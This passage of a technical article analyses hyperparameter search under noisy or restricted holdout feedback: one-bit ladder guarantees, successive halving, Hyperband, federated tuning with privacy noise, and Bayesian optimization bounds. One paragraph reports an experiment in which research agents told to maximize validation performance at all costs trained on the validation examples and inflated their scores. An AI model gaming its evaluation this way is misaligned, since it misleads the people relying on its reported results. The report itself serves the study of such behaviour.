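The proof again counts what the search could have seen. Suppose the search's own random choices are fixed. Its next candidate then depends only on the training data and the answers so far, so each possible string of answers leads to one particular model. Anyone could in principle list all these models without looking at the holdout, and the bound for a fixed list covers every one of them. The first candidate always counts as an improvement, so the number of strings that end at the *j*-th improvement is at most the number of ways to place the other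 *j* − 1 among *T* − 1 queries:

*N_j* = (*T* − 1 choose *j* − 1)

Error at the *j*-th improvement ≤ √(ln(2*N_j*/δ_*j*)/(2*n*))

Here δ_*j* is the share of the failure probability assigned to that improvement, usually 5% divided by *K*. For 50 queries, 7 improvements and 5,000 examples, Bertran and colleagues calculate a margin of ±2.4 points at the first improvement and ±4.7 at the seventh.

With 1,000 queries and 10,000 examples, about 1.4 quadrillion strings could lead to the seventh improvement. The bound is still only ±4.5 points because it depends on the logarithm of that number. A budget of 20 improvements, the number found in Karpathy's 700 experiments, gives ±7.0 points. These bounds include every constant. They shrink when accuracy is far from 50%, falling to about ±2.7 and ±4.2 points near 90%.

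Most of the protection comes from limiting the number of "yes" answers. Without that limit, 1,000 answers could form 2^1,000 different strings, and the bound would be ±19 points. *SparseValidate*, an earlier mechanism from Dwork and colleagues, uses the same principle for any yes-or-no question about the holdout.

Chance alone can use up the budget. If 1,000 equally good candidates had scores that differed only by chance, about seven would set a new record, counting the first. A budget of 7 would leave little room for real improvements.

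The evaluator must also set both limits before the search starts, because choosing them afterwards invalidates the proof. The search must have no other source of information about the holdout. This condition fails if the search uses a language model whose original training data included the holdout.

### The guarantees and small improvements

The table compares the guarantees with all constants included. The last column shows how many examples each needs to guarantee an error of at most 0.5 points over 1,000 queries.

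| Feedback | Guaranteed error with 10,000 examples | Blur that the guarantee requires | Examples needed for ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, candidates fixed in advance | ±2.3 points | none | 210,000 |
| Noise on every answer | ±32 points | noise of 6.5 points | 41 million |
| Thresholdout, budget of 10 | none | no setting works | 7 billion |
| Ladder | ±16 points | step of about 5 points | 400 million |
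| One-bit ladder, 7 improvements | ±4.5 points | size of each gain hidden | 810,000 |
| One-bit ladder, 20 improvements | ±7.0 points | size of each gain hidden | 2 million |

With 10,000 examples, even a list fixed in advance doesn't guarantee scores accurate enough to certify a gain of 0.5 points. The mechanisms differ more in which improvements the search can detect. Noise of 6.5 points is 13 to 65 times the size of a typical improvement, and a 5-point step is 10 to 50 times the size. A keep-if-better search would rarely find a single change big enough to pass such a step. The one-bit ladder reports any gain on the holdout, however small, until its budget runs out. It is therefore the only realistic choice of the four for an evaluator who needs a proof and has a holdout of this size.

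The same figures show why few practitioners use the other guarantees. Jung and colleagues wrote in 2019 that this research had little impact on practice, largely because its bounds beat simple data splitting only on enormous datasets.

### Guarantees and observed overfitting

Ordinary searches overfit far less than the worst case. The broadest evidence comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which found little overfitting in 120 past Kaggle competitions involving many kinds of data and models. Kaggle typically rounded its public scores only to the fifth decimal place, so competitors received almost exact feedback.

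But Kaggle limited how often people could submit, and an automated search can make far more queries. In the photo-quality contest that Blum and Hardt replayed, 200 teams made 1,785 valid submissions, or about nine each. There was little overfitting on the 3,600 public examples, but that is weak evidence of how much one agent would overfit with 1,000 queries.

In more recent one-bit runs with research agents on five classification tasks, Bertran and colleagues found gaps of 0.0 to 1.9 points between the holdout and untouched data. Their tightest intervals allowed errors of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Some of each gap is ordinary sampling error, because the untouched set is finite too. The same agents also showed no overfitting on any of eight tasks when they received full numerical scores. The restriction provided a guarantee, but these results suggest there was little overfitting for it to prevent.

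One explanation is that real candidates resemble one another. Suppose 1,000 changes have no effect on true accuracy, and each produces a model that disagrees with the incumbent on 2% of 10,000 examples. The highest-scoring one would appear to beat the incumbent by about 0.46 points, which is much smaller than ±32 points but as large as a typical improvement. A search can therefore stay far from the worst case and still accept changes that don't improve true accuracy.

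Another explanation is that searches may make little use of old answers. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* derives better bounds for analysts whose adaptivity is limited, for example because they rely mainly on recent results. Rogers and colleagues point out that an evaluator can use such bounds only after verifying that the search behaves this way, which is hard when the search is run by an agent that writes its own code.

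An inflated score does no harm if the search still picks the best model. Overtuning is more damaging. It occurs when continued optimization of the validation score leads the search to choose a worse model than one it already had. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large body of benchmark data and found that overtuning was more common than researchers had assumed, though usually mild and only occasionally severe. According to Bertran and colleagues' summary of the results, the chosen settings sometimes generalized worse than the defaults or the first settings tried.

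The paired standard error helps explain this pattern. With 10,000 examples and 2% disagreement, a change that lowers true accuracy by 0.1 points still beats the incumbent on the holdout about 24% of the time. A change that lowers it by 0.5 points does so about once in 5,000 attempts, but with 1,000 examples it beats the incumbent about 13% of the time. Small mistakes are therefore common even with a fairly large holdout, while larger ones are mostly a risk when the holdout is small. This fits the large gaps that Hu and Tang measured with their smallest holdout.

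The one-bit ladder accepts these harmful changes as readily as exact scores do, because it has no minimum step. Its proof limits the gap between the incumbent's holdout score and its true score, but the incumbent may still be slightly worse than its predecessor. An acceptance threshold addresses that problem more directly, but it also rejects some real gains.

Restricting scores doesn't help if the search can read the holdout. In a separate test, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize validation performance at all costs. Some agents trained on those examples. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the result on untouched data. In their other experiments, the holdout was outside the agents' workspace and a separate program returned the feedback.

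## Successive halving and Hyperband with noisy scores

Successive halving scores candidates several times during training and permanently drops those that are behind, whereas random search can wait until training is over to score them. Dropping candidates early saves a lot of computation when scores are accurate, but when scores are noisy, each round is another chance to drop a good candidate by mistake. Successive halving also needs more score queries than a random search that uses a similar amount of computation.

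### From 81 configurations to one

A configuration is one choice of values for the hyperparameters. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2018), in *Hyperband*, give an example in which no configuration may train for more than 81 epochs, or passes over the training data. Despite the method's name, this schedule keeps a third of the configurations at each cut:

| Round | Configurations | Epochs each has trained | Number kept |
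|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | |

The four cuts use 81 + 27 + 9 + 3 = 120 scores. If the survivors resume training where they stopped, the whole schedule takes 297 epochs, less than four full training runs.

Starting with 81 configurations assumes that one epoch is enough to separate good from bad. If it isn't, it would be better to start with fewer and train each for longer. Hyperband avoids this choice by running several schedules, called brackets. The example has five, which start with 81, 27, 9, 6 and 5 configurations and train them for 1, 3, 9, 27 and 81 epochs, respectively, before the first comparison. The last bracket makes no early cuts, so it is ordinary random search. Together, the five brackets use 187 scores and require about as much training as 17 full runs.

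On three image datasets, Li and colleagues found that Hyperband was more than 20 times as fast as random search. Repeating only Hyperband's most aggressive bracket did even better on two of the datasets. These tests used exact scores on validation sets of 2,000 to 10,000 images.

### How mistakes compound over four cuts

Suppose the true performance of two configurations differs by a gap *g*, and each score carries independent noise with standard deviation *v*. The noise in the difference between the scores is then √2 · *v*, and the chance that the worse configuration scores higher is:

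P(misranking) = Φ(−*g*/(√2 · *v*))

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *x*. For a gap of 1 point, the chance is about 1% with noise of 0.3 points and 24% with noise of 1 point.

Suppose one of the 81 configurations is 1 point better than the other 80, which are all equally good, and each score has new noise of 1 point. The best configuration survives the four cuts with probabilities of about 71%, 71%, 68% and 63%, so its chance of surviving all four is only about 22%.

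| Noise in each score | Chance of misranking two configurations 1 point apart | Chance that the best configuration survives all four cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 points | 1% | 97% |
| 0.82 points | 19% | 31% |
| 1 point | 24% | 22% |
| 2.25 points | 38% | 6% |

The search should still make cuts in rounds rather than judge every configuration once. If each of the 81 configurations were scored once, with noise of 1 point, the best one would come first only about 9% of the time, because noise would usually lift at least one of the other 80 above it. In successive halving, a configuration that got a lucky score in one round would need another in the next to stay ahead.

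This benefit is smaller with sampling error, because a configuration that happens to suit the holdout questions tends to keep its advantage from one cut to the next.

### Early scores are already unreliable

The table assumes that the best configuration is 1 point ahead from the first epoch. Real configurations learn at different speeds, and one with a low learning rate may start slowly but end with the best score. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) states that successive halving works well only if configurations rank similarly after short and long training.

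In *PASHA*, Bohdal, Balles and colleagues (2022) found that one epoch of training was enough to avoid bad neural network designs, but not always enough to find the best. They trained 256 designs for one epoch, picked the highest-scoring one, and retrained it for 200 epochs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the chosen design reached 65.6% accuracy, compared with an average of 42.8% for a design picked at random and 71.7% for a full successive-halving search. On the easier CIFAR-10, the one-epoch choice was only about half a point behind the full search.

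Early results can be less informative than that. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared harnesses, the rules that decide which earlier solutions a language model builds on as it repeatedly improves a solution to a mathematical problem. They tested 12 combinations of model and problem. After 10% of a run, the rank correlation between current and final performance was between 0 and 0.47. Halfway through, it was above 0.7 for 11 of the 12 combinations. By comparison, the first cut in the 81-epoch schedule comes after little more than 1% of full training.

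A time for the first cut that is safe in one setting may not be safe in another. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) examined direct preference optimization, a way of fine-tuning language models on pairs of better and worse answers. Choosing a configuration early sometimes sacrificed little or no performance, but the best time to choose differed between model sizes, and waiting longer didn't always improve the choice.

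Added noise weakens a correlation that may already be weak. Suppose early scores and final performance follow bell curves with correlation ρ. The best of 81 configurations is typically 2.43 standard deviations above average, and the top third starts at 0.43. The chance that the best one survives the first cut is then about:

Φ((2.43ρ − 0.43)/√(1 − ρ²))

If the early scores have a standard deviation of *S*, evaluator noise with standard deviation *a* multiplies ρ by 1/√(1 + *a*²/*S*²), the same factor that reduced random search's gain earlier. When ρ is 0.7 without this noise, adding noise equal to *S* lowers the best configuration's chance of survival from 96% to 81%. When ρ is 0.47, the chance falls from 79% to 66%. A random cut would keep the best configuration 33% of the time.

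In the first round, however, *S* is often large because some configurations fail badly. The final accuracies of the randomly picked designs on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 18 points, so a point of noise would hardly interfere with removing the worst. The differences are much smaller among the survivors. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, found that hyperparameters usually caused more variation than random seeds across a whole search, but about the same amount among the top 25% of configurations.

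The first cut in the schedule above keeps the top third of configurations. After that, noise may often change which configuration survives, but its replacement may be almost as good. Losing an exceptional configuration in the first round, especially one that starts slowly, is the more serious mistake.

### What the error bound says about noise

Mathematicians study this kind of selection as a bandit problem, in which a player has a fixed number of pulls to find the best of several slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts. Karnin, Koren and Somekh (2013) proposed sequential halving for this problem in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*. The method splits the pulls equally between stages. In each stage, it averages each arm's payouts from that stage and drops the worse half of the arms.

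Lalitha, Kalantari and colleagues (2023), in *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances*, restate the original guarantee. With *K* arms and *n* pulls:

P(wrong arm) ≤ 3 · log₂*K* · exp(−*n*/(8 · *H*₂ · log₂*K*))

*H*₂ = max over *i* ≥ 2 of *i*/Δ_*i*²

Here Δ_*i* is the gap between the best arm and the *i*-th best, so *H*₂ is large when many arms are nearly as good as the best. The formula has no noise term because the payouts lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4.

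Lalitha and colleagues also prove a version for normally distributed noise of known size. If every arm has the same noise variance σ² and the top two arms differ by Δ, it becomes:

P(wrong arm) ≤ 2 · log₂*K* · exp(−*n*Δ²/(4 · *K* · σ² · log₂*K*))

The number of pulls needed for a given level of confidence grows in proportion to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the number. For 64 arms and a gap of 1 point, a 95% guarantee takes about 760 pulls with noise of 0.3 points and about 8,400 with noise of 1 point. Scoring every surviving configuration once per stage would take only 126 pulls. This worst-case bound is pessimistic, but its dependence on variance is a useful guide.

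A better elimination rule can't remove the difficulty entirely. Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, proved that for any strategy there is some problem on which its chance of error is at least about exp(−*n*/(*H* · log *K*)), where *H* is the sum of 1/Δ² over the inferior arms.

Most searches don't need the single best configuration, and a bound that demands it becomes useless when the runner-up is only 0.01 points behind. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) bounds the chance that sequential halving returns an arm more than ε worse than the best:

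P(more than ε below the best) ≤ 3 · log₂*K* · exp(−ε²*n*/(32 · *K* · log₂*K*))

This bound depends on how much loss the searcher will accept, however close the leading arms are.

### Why more training doesn't average the noise away

All these bounds assume that each pull is an independent draw whose average is the arm's true quality. But in hyperparameter tuning, a pull usually means more training, which changes the model instead of measuring the same one again.

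Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analysed successive halving under the assumption that each configuration's loss converges to a final value at an unknown rate. The method compares the latest losses without averaging them. They prove that it finds the best configuration if the budget is large enough to bring the losses close to their final values, within half the relevant gap between the best configuration's final loss and a competitor's.

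If the evaluator adds fresh noise to every answer, the reported losses never converge, however long the models train, so the theorem no longer applies. With 1 point of noise, a fully trained model's score still changes by about a point between queries. The search can average out this noise only by querying the same model repeatedly, which also reveals the exact holdout score.

Averaging does work when each round brings new test cases. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, used recorded results to simulate choosing among 34 runs of AI coding agents on 48 software-repair tasks. In each round of successive halving, the surviving agents attempted tasks they hadn't seen, so the noise from which tasks were drawn gradually averaged out. The method reached its target for 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent on every task. It was the cheapest method on six of seven benchmarks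 and tied on the seventh.

However, a choice counted as correct if a statistical test couldn't distinguish the agent from the best affordable one. This was a lenient standard, since 40% of all pairs on the software-repair benchmark were indistinguishable. The advantage narrowed when Srinivasan and Menzies required the exact best agent, or when the method didn't know in advance what each task would cost. That fits the theory, in which finding a good arm is much easier than finding the best one.

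### More queries for the same protection

Successive halving uses many queries because it tries many configurations, not because it queries each one often. According to Jamieson and Talwalkar, it observes about two losses per configuration when it drops half of them each round, compared with one for a method that trains them all equally. The schedule above needs 120 scores for its cuts, while a random search over 16 configurations needs 16.

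If an evaluator protects the holdout with differential privacy and fixes the total leakage, each of those 120 answers must be noisier than the answers random search gets. Under the simplest accounting rule, the noise grows in proportion to the number of answers, so it would be 7.5 times as large. *DP-Hype* (Liebenow, Peinemann and Mohammadi, 2025) notes that under tighter accounting it grows roughly with the square root of that number. The factor would then be 2.7. If random search gets noise of 0.3 points, successive halving gets 2.25 points under the simplest rule and 0.82 under the tighter one.

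The choice of accounting can determine whether random search or successive halving is more likely to find the best configuration. Suppose one of the same 81 configurations is better than the rest by 1 point. A random search that trains 16 of them includes the good one 20% of the time and then picks it 92% of the time, for an overall chance of 18%. Successive halving finds it 31% of the time when the noise is 0.82 points, but only 6% of the time when it is 2.25. These chances would be lower if the good configuration didn't stand out from the first epoch. Successive halving also does less than a quarter as much training as the random search.

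Plain successive halving may not need this noise if the only aim is to prevent adaptive overfitting. When a program draws all 81 configurations at random before it sees any scores, it uses the scores only to decide which models continue training. With fixed seeds, there are only 405 models the schedule could score, one for each configuration at each of five training lengths. The bound for a fixed list covers all of them, so on a holdout of 10,000 examples, all exact scores are within 2.2 points of the truth with 95% probability.

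The same argument applies to Hyperband when it samples configurations at random. The argument fails if the search uses earlier scores to propose new configurations, or if a research agent looks at the results of one bracket before designing the next. An evaluator who can't check how the search chooses candidates can't rely on the argument. It also doesn't help keep the holdout records private, because even a fixed list of exact scores reveals something about them.

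### Federated tuning with noisy scores

Privacy was the concern in the most direct comparison of these methods under noise. Kuo, Thaker and colleagues (2022), in *On Noisy Evaluation in Federated Hyperparameter Tuning*, studied federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Clients available for evaluation |
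|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | classifying images | 100 |
| FEMNIST | classifying images of handwritten characters | 360 |
| StackOverflow | predicting the next word or word fragment | 3,678 |
| Reddit | predicting the next word or word fragment | 9,928 |

Kuo and colleagues used four methods to tune five hyperparameters. The models were two-layer networks for both images and text, which was small even for 2022. Random search and TPE, a form of Bayesian optimization, each tried 16 configurations. Hyperband used five brackets, and BOHB combined Hyperband's schedule with TPE's way of proposing configurations. Every method had the same budget of 6,480 training rounds, with at most 405 for any one configuration. The comparison did not count the resources used for evaluation, which favoured the methods that evaluate more often.

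The first experiments used random search and varied the number of clients that scored each configuration. Scoring on very few clients raised the median error of the chosen model by up to 8 points on CIFAR10 and up to 2 points on the other datasets. About 100 clients were enough to come close to the result from using all of them. Small samples did more harm when clients had very different data. Error could also rise sharply when the sample favoured clients on which the model already did well, reaching 90% in the worst case on CIFAR10.

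They then added privacy noise to random search at five levels. The privacy parameter ε limits how much the answers may depend on any one client, so a smaller ε means more noise. On all four datasets, the search with ε = 1 and fewer than 1% of clients did about as well as choosing hyperparameters at random. With ε = 0.1, it often failed on CIFAR10 even with all 100 clients, and it needed at least 30% of clients on the other datasets.

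The final comparison covered all four methods and scored configurations on 1% of clients with ε = 100, a very loose privacy setting. On every dataset, either Hyperband or BOHB was the best method without noise, and that same method became the worst with noise. In several cases Hyperband or BOHB did no better than random guessing.

Kuo and colleagues suspect that these methods already tolerate as much noise as they can by judging partly trained models, and that the extra noise overwhelms them. Their privacy mechanism also treated early cuts harshly. For a method that keeps the top *k* configurations in each of *T* rounds, using *m* clients, it adds Laplace noise to every score with a scale of:

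2*Tk*/(ε*m*)

One percent of CIFAR10's evaluation clients is a single client. With ε = 100, picking one configuration in a single round would need noise of 2 points. The first of four cuts, which keeps 27 configurations, would need 216 points, making the selection close to random. On Reddit, where 1% is 99 clients, the same cut would need about 2.2 points. Hyperband runs several brackets with more than four rounds in total, which raises the noise further. Kuo and colleagues chose a simple mechanism as a baseline and acknowledge that better ones might do less damage.

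A central holdout differs from the federated tests in ways that mostly help the search. It scores every configuration on the same examples, whereas each federated evaluation drew a new sample of clients, so a configuration could lose because its clients were harder. The privacy noise was also larger in the federated tests because it had to hide everything about a client, and one client can make up 1% or even 100% of a score. In a holdout of 10,000 examples, each example makes up 0.01%, so the 216 points of noise for the first cut would shrink to 0.02 points.

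An ε of 100 would give no useful guarantee against overfitting, though. Limiting the expected overfitting to about 5 points requires an ε of about 0.05, which would raise the noise for that cut back to 43 points. The ranking of methods in the federated tests therefore shows the risk of heavy noise but is a poor guide to the effect of 0.3 points of noise. Those tests also judged the final models on all the evaluation clients, including the ones that had guided the search, so they couldn't show whether noise had reduced overfitting.

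Later work shows that stopping weak runs early can still help when scores are imperfect. Gupta and colleagues started several harnesses, dropped the weak runs partway through, and gave their remaining budget to the survivors. This beat both committing to one randomly chosen harness and running a mixture without cuts. But the imperfections came from randomness in the searches. Neither this experiment nor the one with coding agents added noise to the scores, so they don't overturn the earlier result.

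### Repairing the schedule

Extra queries help most in the late rounds, where few configurations remain. In the example with noise of 1 point, querying each of the last 12 scores four times and averaging the answers raises the chance of keeping the best configuration through all four cuts from 22% to 40%. This takes 36 extra queries and no extra training. If the evaluator compensates for the extra queries by increasing all the noise in proportion, to 1.3 points, the chance is still about 25%. Querying each of the 81 first-round scores four times would take 243 extra queries.

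If the evaluator stores each model's score and returns it on repeat queries to prevent averaging, the search can't get a new noisy score for a configuration until the next round, when longer training has produced a different model.

Keeping more configurations at the first cut helps little on its own. With noise of 1 point, keeping 40 instead of 27 raises the best configuration's chance of surviving that cut from 71% to 84%. But if the second cut still leaves nine, it removes a larger share of the configurations, and the chance of surviving both cuts stays at about 50%. To gain much, the search has to keep and train the extra configurations for several rounds.

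Making the first cut after more training saves queries and avoids the least reliable comparisons. The Hyperband bracket that starts with nine configurations, each trained for nine epochs, needs only 12 scores for its cuts. It suits a search whose early scores are poor predictors of final performance, but it tries nine configurations instead of 81.

PASHA, a method by Bohdal and colleagues, starts with a low limit on training and raises it only while the rankings of configurations in the two most advanced rounds disagree. It uses soft ranking, which treats configurations as tied when their scores differ by less than a tolerance. PASHA estimates this tolerance from pairs of configurations that repeatedly swap places during training, assuming that such pairs are about equally good.

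With exact ranking, this method saved little time on CIFAR-100. Small fluctuations kept changing the order of the configurations, so the search always ran to the full 200 epochs and took 2.8 hours, compared with 3.2 hours for the standard method. With soft ranking, the search took 0.9 hours and chose equally accurate models. Soft ranking is used to decide when to stop training, and doesn't protect a configuration from being eliminated because of an unlucky score. If an evaluator added a lot of noise, more pairs would swap places and the tolerance would grow, so the search might stop because it could no longer distinguish the configurations.

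Liebenow and colleagues avoid repeated noisy scores in federated learning by having clients vote on configurations. Each client trains and tests every configuration on its own data and votes for a few of them, and the system releases only a noisy total of the votes. The privacy loss doesn't depend on the number of configurations, and the method found good hyperparameters even with strict privacy settings. But every client has to do its own training, and the clients' data must be similar enough that a configuration that works well for one client also works well for the others.

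## Bayesian optimization with noisy scores

Random search and successive halving evaluate each candidate only by its own scores. Bayesian optimization also learns how the settings affect the score, so a result for one learning rate improves its predictions for similar ones. This lets it average out noise across different candidates without scoring any of them twice. But it needs a statistical model of the errors in the scores, and restricted feedback, such as rounded or thresholded scores, can make that model wrong.

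In *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, Frazier (2018) recommends the method when each evaluation takes minutes or hours, there are fewer than about 20 settings to tune, and at most a few hundred evaluations can be run. The method usually models the score with a Gaussian process, and an acquisition rule uses the model's predictions and their uncertainties to pick the next trial. TPE and BOHB, the Bayesian methods in the federated tests, use a simpler model of which settings tend to score well.

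### Predicting a score from its neighbours

Before any trials, a Gaussian process assumes that the true performance of each configuration follows a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation between any two configurations, which is higher the closer their settings are. Each score equals the true performance plus independent noise with standard deviation *v*. After some trials, the prediction for a configuration *x* and the variance of that prediction are:

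μ(*x*) = *m* + k(*x*)ᵀ(K + *v*²I)⁻¹(y − *m*)

σ²(*x*) = *s*² − k(*x*)ᵀ(K + *v*²I)⁻¹k(*x*)

Here y is the list of scores so far, K holds the covariances among the configurations already tried, k(*x*) holds their covariances with *x*, and I is the identity matrix. With more noise, each score changes the prediction less and leaves it more uncertain.

Suppose *m* is 72 points, *s* is 0.5, and the first trial scores 73. The table gives the predictions for the configuration in that trial and for a neighbour whose performance has a correlation of 0.8 with it. The last row uses noise of 0.67 points, which is the result of adding noise of 0.6 to existing noise of 0.3 (√(0.3² + 0.6²) = 0.67).

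| Noise in the score | Configuration tried | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| none | 73.00 ± 0.00 | 72.80 ± 0.30 |
| 0.3 points | 72.74 ± 0.26 | 72.59 ± 0.36 |
| 0.67 points | 72.36 ± 0.40 | 72.29 ± 0.44 |

An exact score removes all the uncertainty about the configuration tried, while a score with noise of 0.67 points removes only a fifth of it. After *n* scores with fresh noise, the variance at that configuration is *s*²*v*²/(*ns*² + *v*²), where *s* is the standard deviation before any of those scores and *v* is the standard deviation of the noise. Five scores with noise of 0.67 points therefore reduce the variance about as much as one with noise of 0.3.

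An optimizer can estimate the performance of a whole region by combining noisy scores from several different configurations within it. If an evaluator stores the first noisy score for each model and returns it for every repeated query, the optimizer can't average out the noise by querying the same model again. It can still average across neighbouring configurations, because each is a new model with new noise.

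Averaging across neighbours does little to reduce sampling error, because similar models share much of it and the Gaussian process fits the shared part as if it were real performance. As the search collects more scores, the Gaussian process's predictions approach the holdout scores rather than the true performance. The noise term *v* should include only errors that are independent across trials, such as seed variation and added noise.

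### Convergence with exact and noisy scores

An acquisition rule has to balance trying configurations that look good against trying ones whose performance is uncertain. The upper confidence bound rule picks the configuration with the highest value of μ(*x*) plus a multiple of σ(*x*). Thompson sampling draws one plausible performance function from the Gaussian process and tries the configuration where that function is highest.

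Theorists judge such rules by simple regret, the gap in true performance between the best possible configuration and the one the search returns. Their results depend on how smoothly performance varies with the settings. The squared exponential kernel describes very smooth functions, while the Matérn kernel describes rougher ones and has a parameter ν that is larger for smoother functions. The table shows how fast simple regret shrinks as the number of evaluations *T* grows in a search over *d* settings, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

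| Kernel | Error with exact scores | Error with noisy scores |
|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential | √*T* · exp(−*C* · *T*^(1/(*d*+1))) | *T*^(−1/2) |
| Matérn | *T*^(−ν/*d*) | *T*^(−ν/(2ν+*d*)) |

*Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound Achieves Nearly Optimal Regret* (Iwazaki, 2025) proves the rates for exact scores, using the upper confidence bound rule. *Improved Regret Analysis in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Iwazaki and Takeno, 2025) proves the rates for noisy scores, using a method that always tries the configuration whose score is most uncertain.

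With two settings and the common choice of ν = 5/2, halving the error takes 1.7 times as many evaluations if the scores are exact and 7 times as many if they are noisy. With four settings, the factors are 3 and 12. Noise therefore slows a search most in its later stages, when the remaining improvements are small.

The convergence rates for exact scores are nearly settled. *Convergence Rates of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling for Efficient Global Optimization* (2026) improves the logarithmic factors for Thompson sampling. It also gives a matching lower bound for one setting with ν = 5/2, where the error can't shrink faster than *T*^(−5/2) times a logarithmic factor.

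For noisy scores, Scarlett, Bogunovic and Cevher (2017), in *Lower Bounds on Regret for Noisy Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, proved that no method can do much better than the rates in the table. To guarantee an average error of at most ε, any search needs at least this many evaluations, up to a constant factor:

Squared exponential: *T* ≳ (*v*²/ε²) · (log(*B*/ε))^(*d*/2)

Matérn: *T* ≳ (*v*²/ε²) · (*B*/ε)^(*d*/ν)

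*B* limits how large and how rough the performance function can be, and the result holds when ε is small compared with *B*. The proof uses an almost flat function with a bump of height 2ε at one of many possible places. Telling a difference of 2ε from noise of size *v* takes on the order of *v*²/ε² scores. The second factor comes from the number of possible places, which grows as ε shrinks because a lower bump can be narrower.

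Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, proved a similar minimum for almost any continuous kernel, not just two. Their result is about cumulative regret, the total shortfall over all the trials. With noisy scores, that total must keep growing, at a rate that depends on how much *T* noisy scores can reveal about the function. Iwazaki showed that with exact scores and a smooth enough function, the total stays below a fixed limit however long the search runs.

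### When five times the noise variance means five times the evaluations

In both lower bounds, the number of evaluations is proportional to the noise variance. If the scores already have noise of size *v* and the evaluator adds independent noise of size *a*, the number needed for the same error grows by a factor of:

1 + *a*²/*v*²

Adding 0.6 points of noise to an existing 0.3 multiplies the number of evaluations needed by 5, so a search that needed 60 would need about 300. If the budget stays the same, the error grows instead, by a factor of about 1.8 with two settings and ν = 5/2.

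The theorem gives a minimum with an unknown constant, so it doesn't prove that a particular search will take exactly five times as long. But the single-configuration example gave the same factor, and it also holds for a simple bowl-shaped function. The error after fitting the bowl to *T* scores is proportional to *v*²/*T*, so the number of evaluations needed to reach a given error is proportional to *v*².

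The same noise slows random search more than Bayesian optimization, because random search cannot pool the scores of similar candidates. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, adding 0.5 points of noise to an existing 0.3 meant trying about twelve times as many candidates, whereas the formula here gives a factor of 3.8. The comparison is rough because the two calculations have different targets.

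The rule applies only when noise limits the search. Even with exact scores, a search needs about (*B*/ε)^(*d*/ν) evaluations under the Matérn kernel to explore the space. The noisy bound exceeds this only when *v* is larger than ε. A rise in noise from 0.3 to 0.67 may therefore matter little if an error of 1 point is acceptable, but it would have its full effect if the search must get within 0.1 points. Iwazaki and Takeno proved a version of this for rough functions with many settings (*d* greater than 2ν). They showed that below a certain noise level, the error shrinks as fast as it would with exact scores, apart from logarithmic factors.

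The fivefold increase also assumes that the existing 0.3 points are noise that averages out over repeated evaluations. If most of it were sampling error from the fixed holdout, the search would start with almost no noise that varies between evaluations, and adding 0.6 points would multiply the number of evaluations needed by far more than five. However, much of the lost precision would only have helped the search fit the holdout.

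Querying the evaluator several times per model reduces the number of training runs needed. If the existing noise comes from seeds and the evaluator adds fresh noise to each query, averaging four queries per model reduces the added noise from 0.6 to 0.3 points. The search then needs only twice as many training runs as it would without added noise, though it makes eight times as many queries.

### When a lucky score becomes the target

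Expected improvement, the most widely used acquisition rule, picks the configuration expected to beat a target *t* by the most, counting any shortfall as zero:

EI(*x*) = (μ(*x*) − *t*) · Φ(*z*) + σ(*x*) · φ(*z*), where *z* = (μ(*x*) − *t*)/σ(*x*)

Φ has the same meaning as in the misranking formula, and φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*. With exact scores, *t* is the best score so far, but noise usually makes the best score too high. If the noise is 0.67 points, the largest upward error among 20 scores is typically about 1.25 points.

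Suppose the incumbent's true accuracy is 72.9%, and the search is choosing between two configurations. One is close to the incumbent, and its predicted accuracy is 73.0 ± 0.2. The other is in a little-explored region, and its predicted accuracy is 72.0 ± 0.6. With a target of 72.9, the expected improvement is 0.14 points for the nearby configuration and 0.02 for the distant one, so the search tries the nearby one.

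If the incumbent scored 74.0 by luck and that became the target, both values would be tiny, but the distant configuration's would be thousands of times larger because only its prediction is uncertain enough to leave any real chance of reaching 74. The search would then choose a configuration whose predicted score is a full point lower, and it could keep exploring unpromising regions for as long as the lucky score remained the target.

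Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement*, compared three targets: the best noisy score, the best prediction anywhere, and the best prediction among the configurations already tried. They proved that the average shortfall per trial shrinks towards zero with either of the prediction targets. For the best noisy score, they could prove only that either the average shortfall shrinks in this way or the best noisy score quickly approaches the true optimum. A lucky score can satisfy the second condition even if the search hasn't found a good configuration.

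They also ran 100 trials on each of six test functions, with 500 evaluations per trial after the initial ones. They scaled each function to a standard deviation of 1 and added noise of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. At the lowest noise level, all three targets worked about equally well. As the noise increased, the best-score target did noticeably worse, especially on the more complex functions. On one four-dimensional function with noise of 0.1, the best noisy score already beat the true optimum after the 40 initial evaluations.

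Noise of a tenth of the candidate spread would reduce random search's gain by less than 1%. The same noise can mislead expected improvement because the search uses the best score, which may be lucky, as the target for choosing every later trial. But the experiment measured the average quality of all the trials, not the quality of the final choice. Wang and colleagues accept that the best-score target may be good enough when the noise is low and only the final configuration matters.

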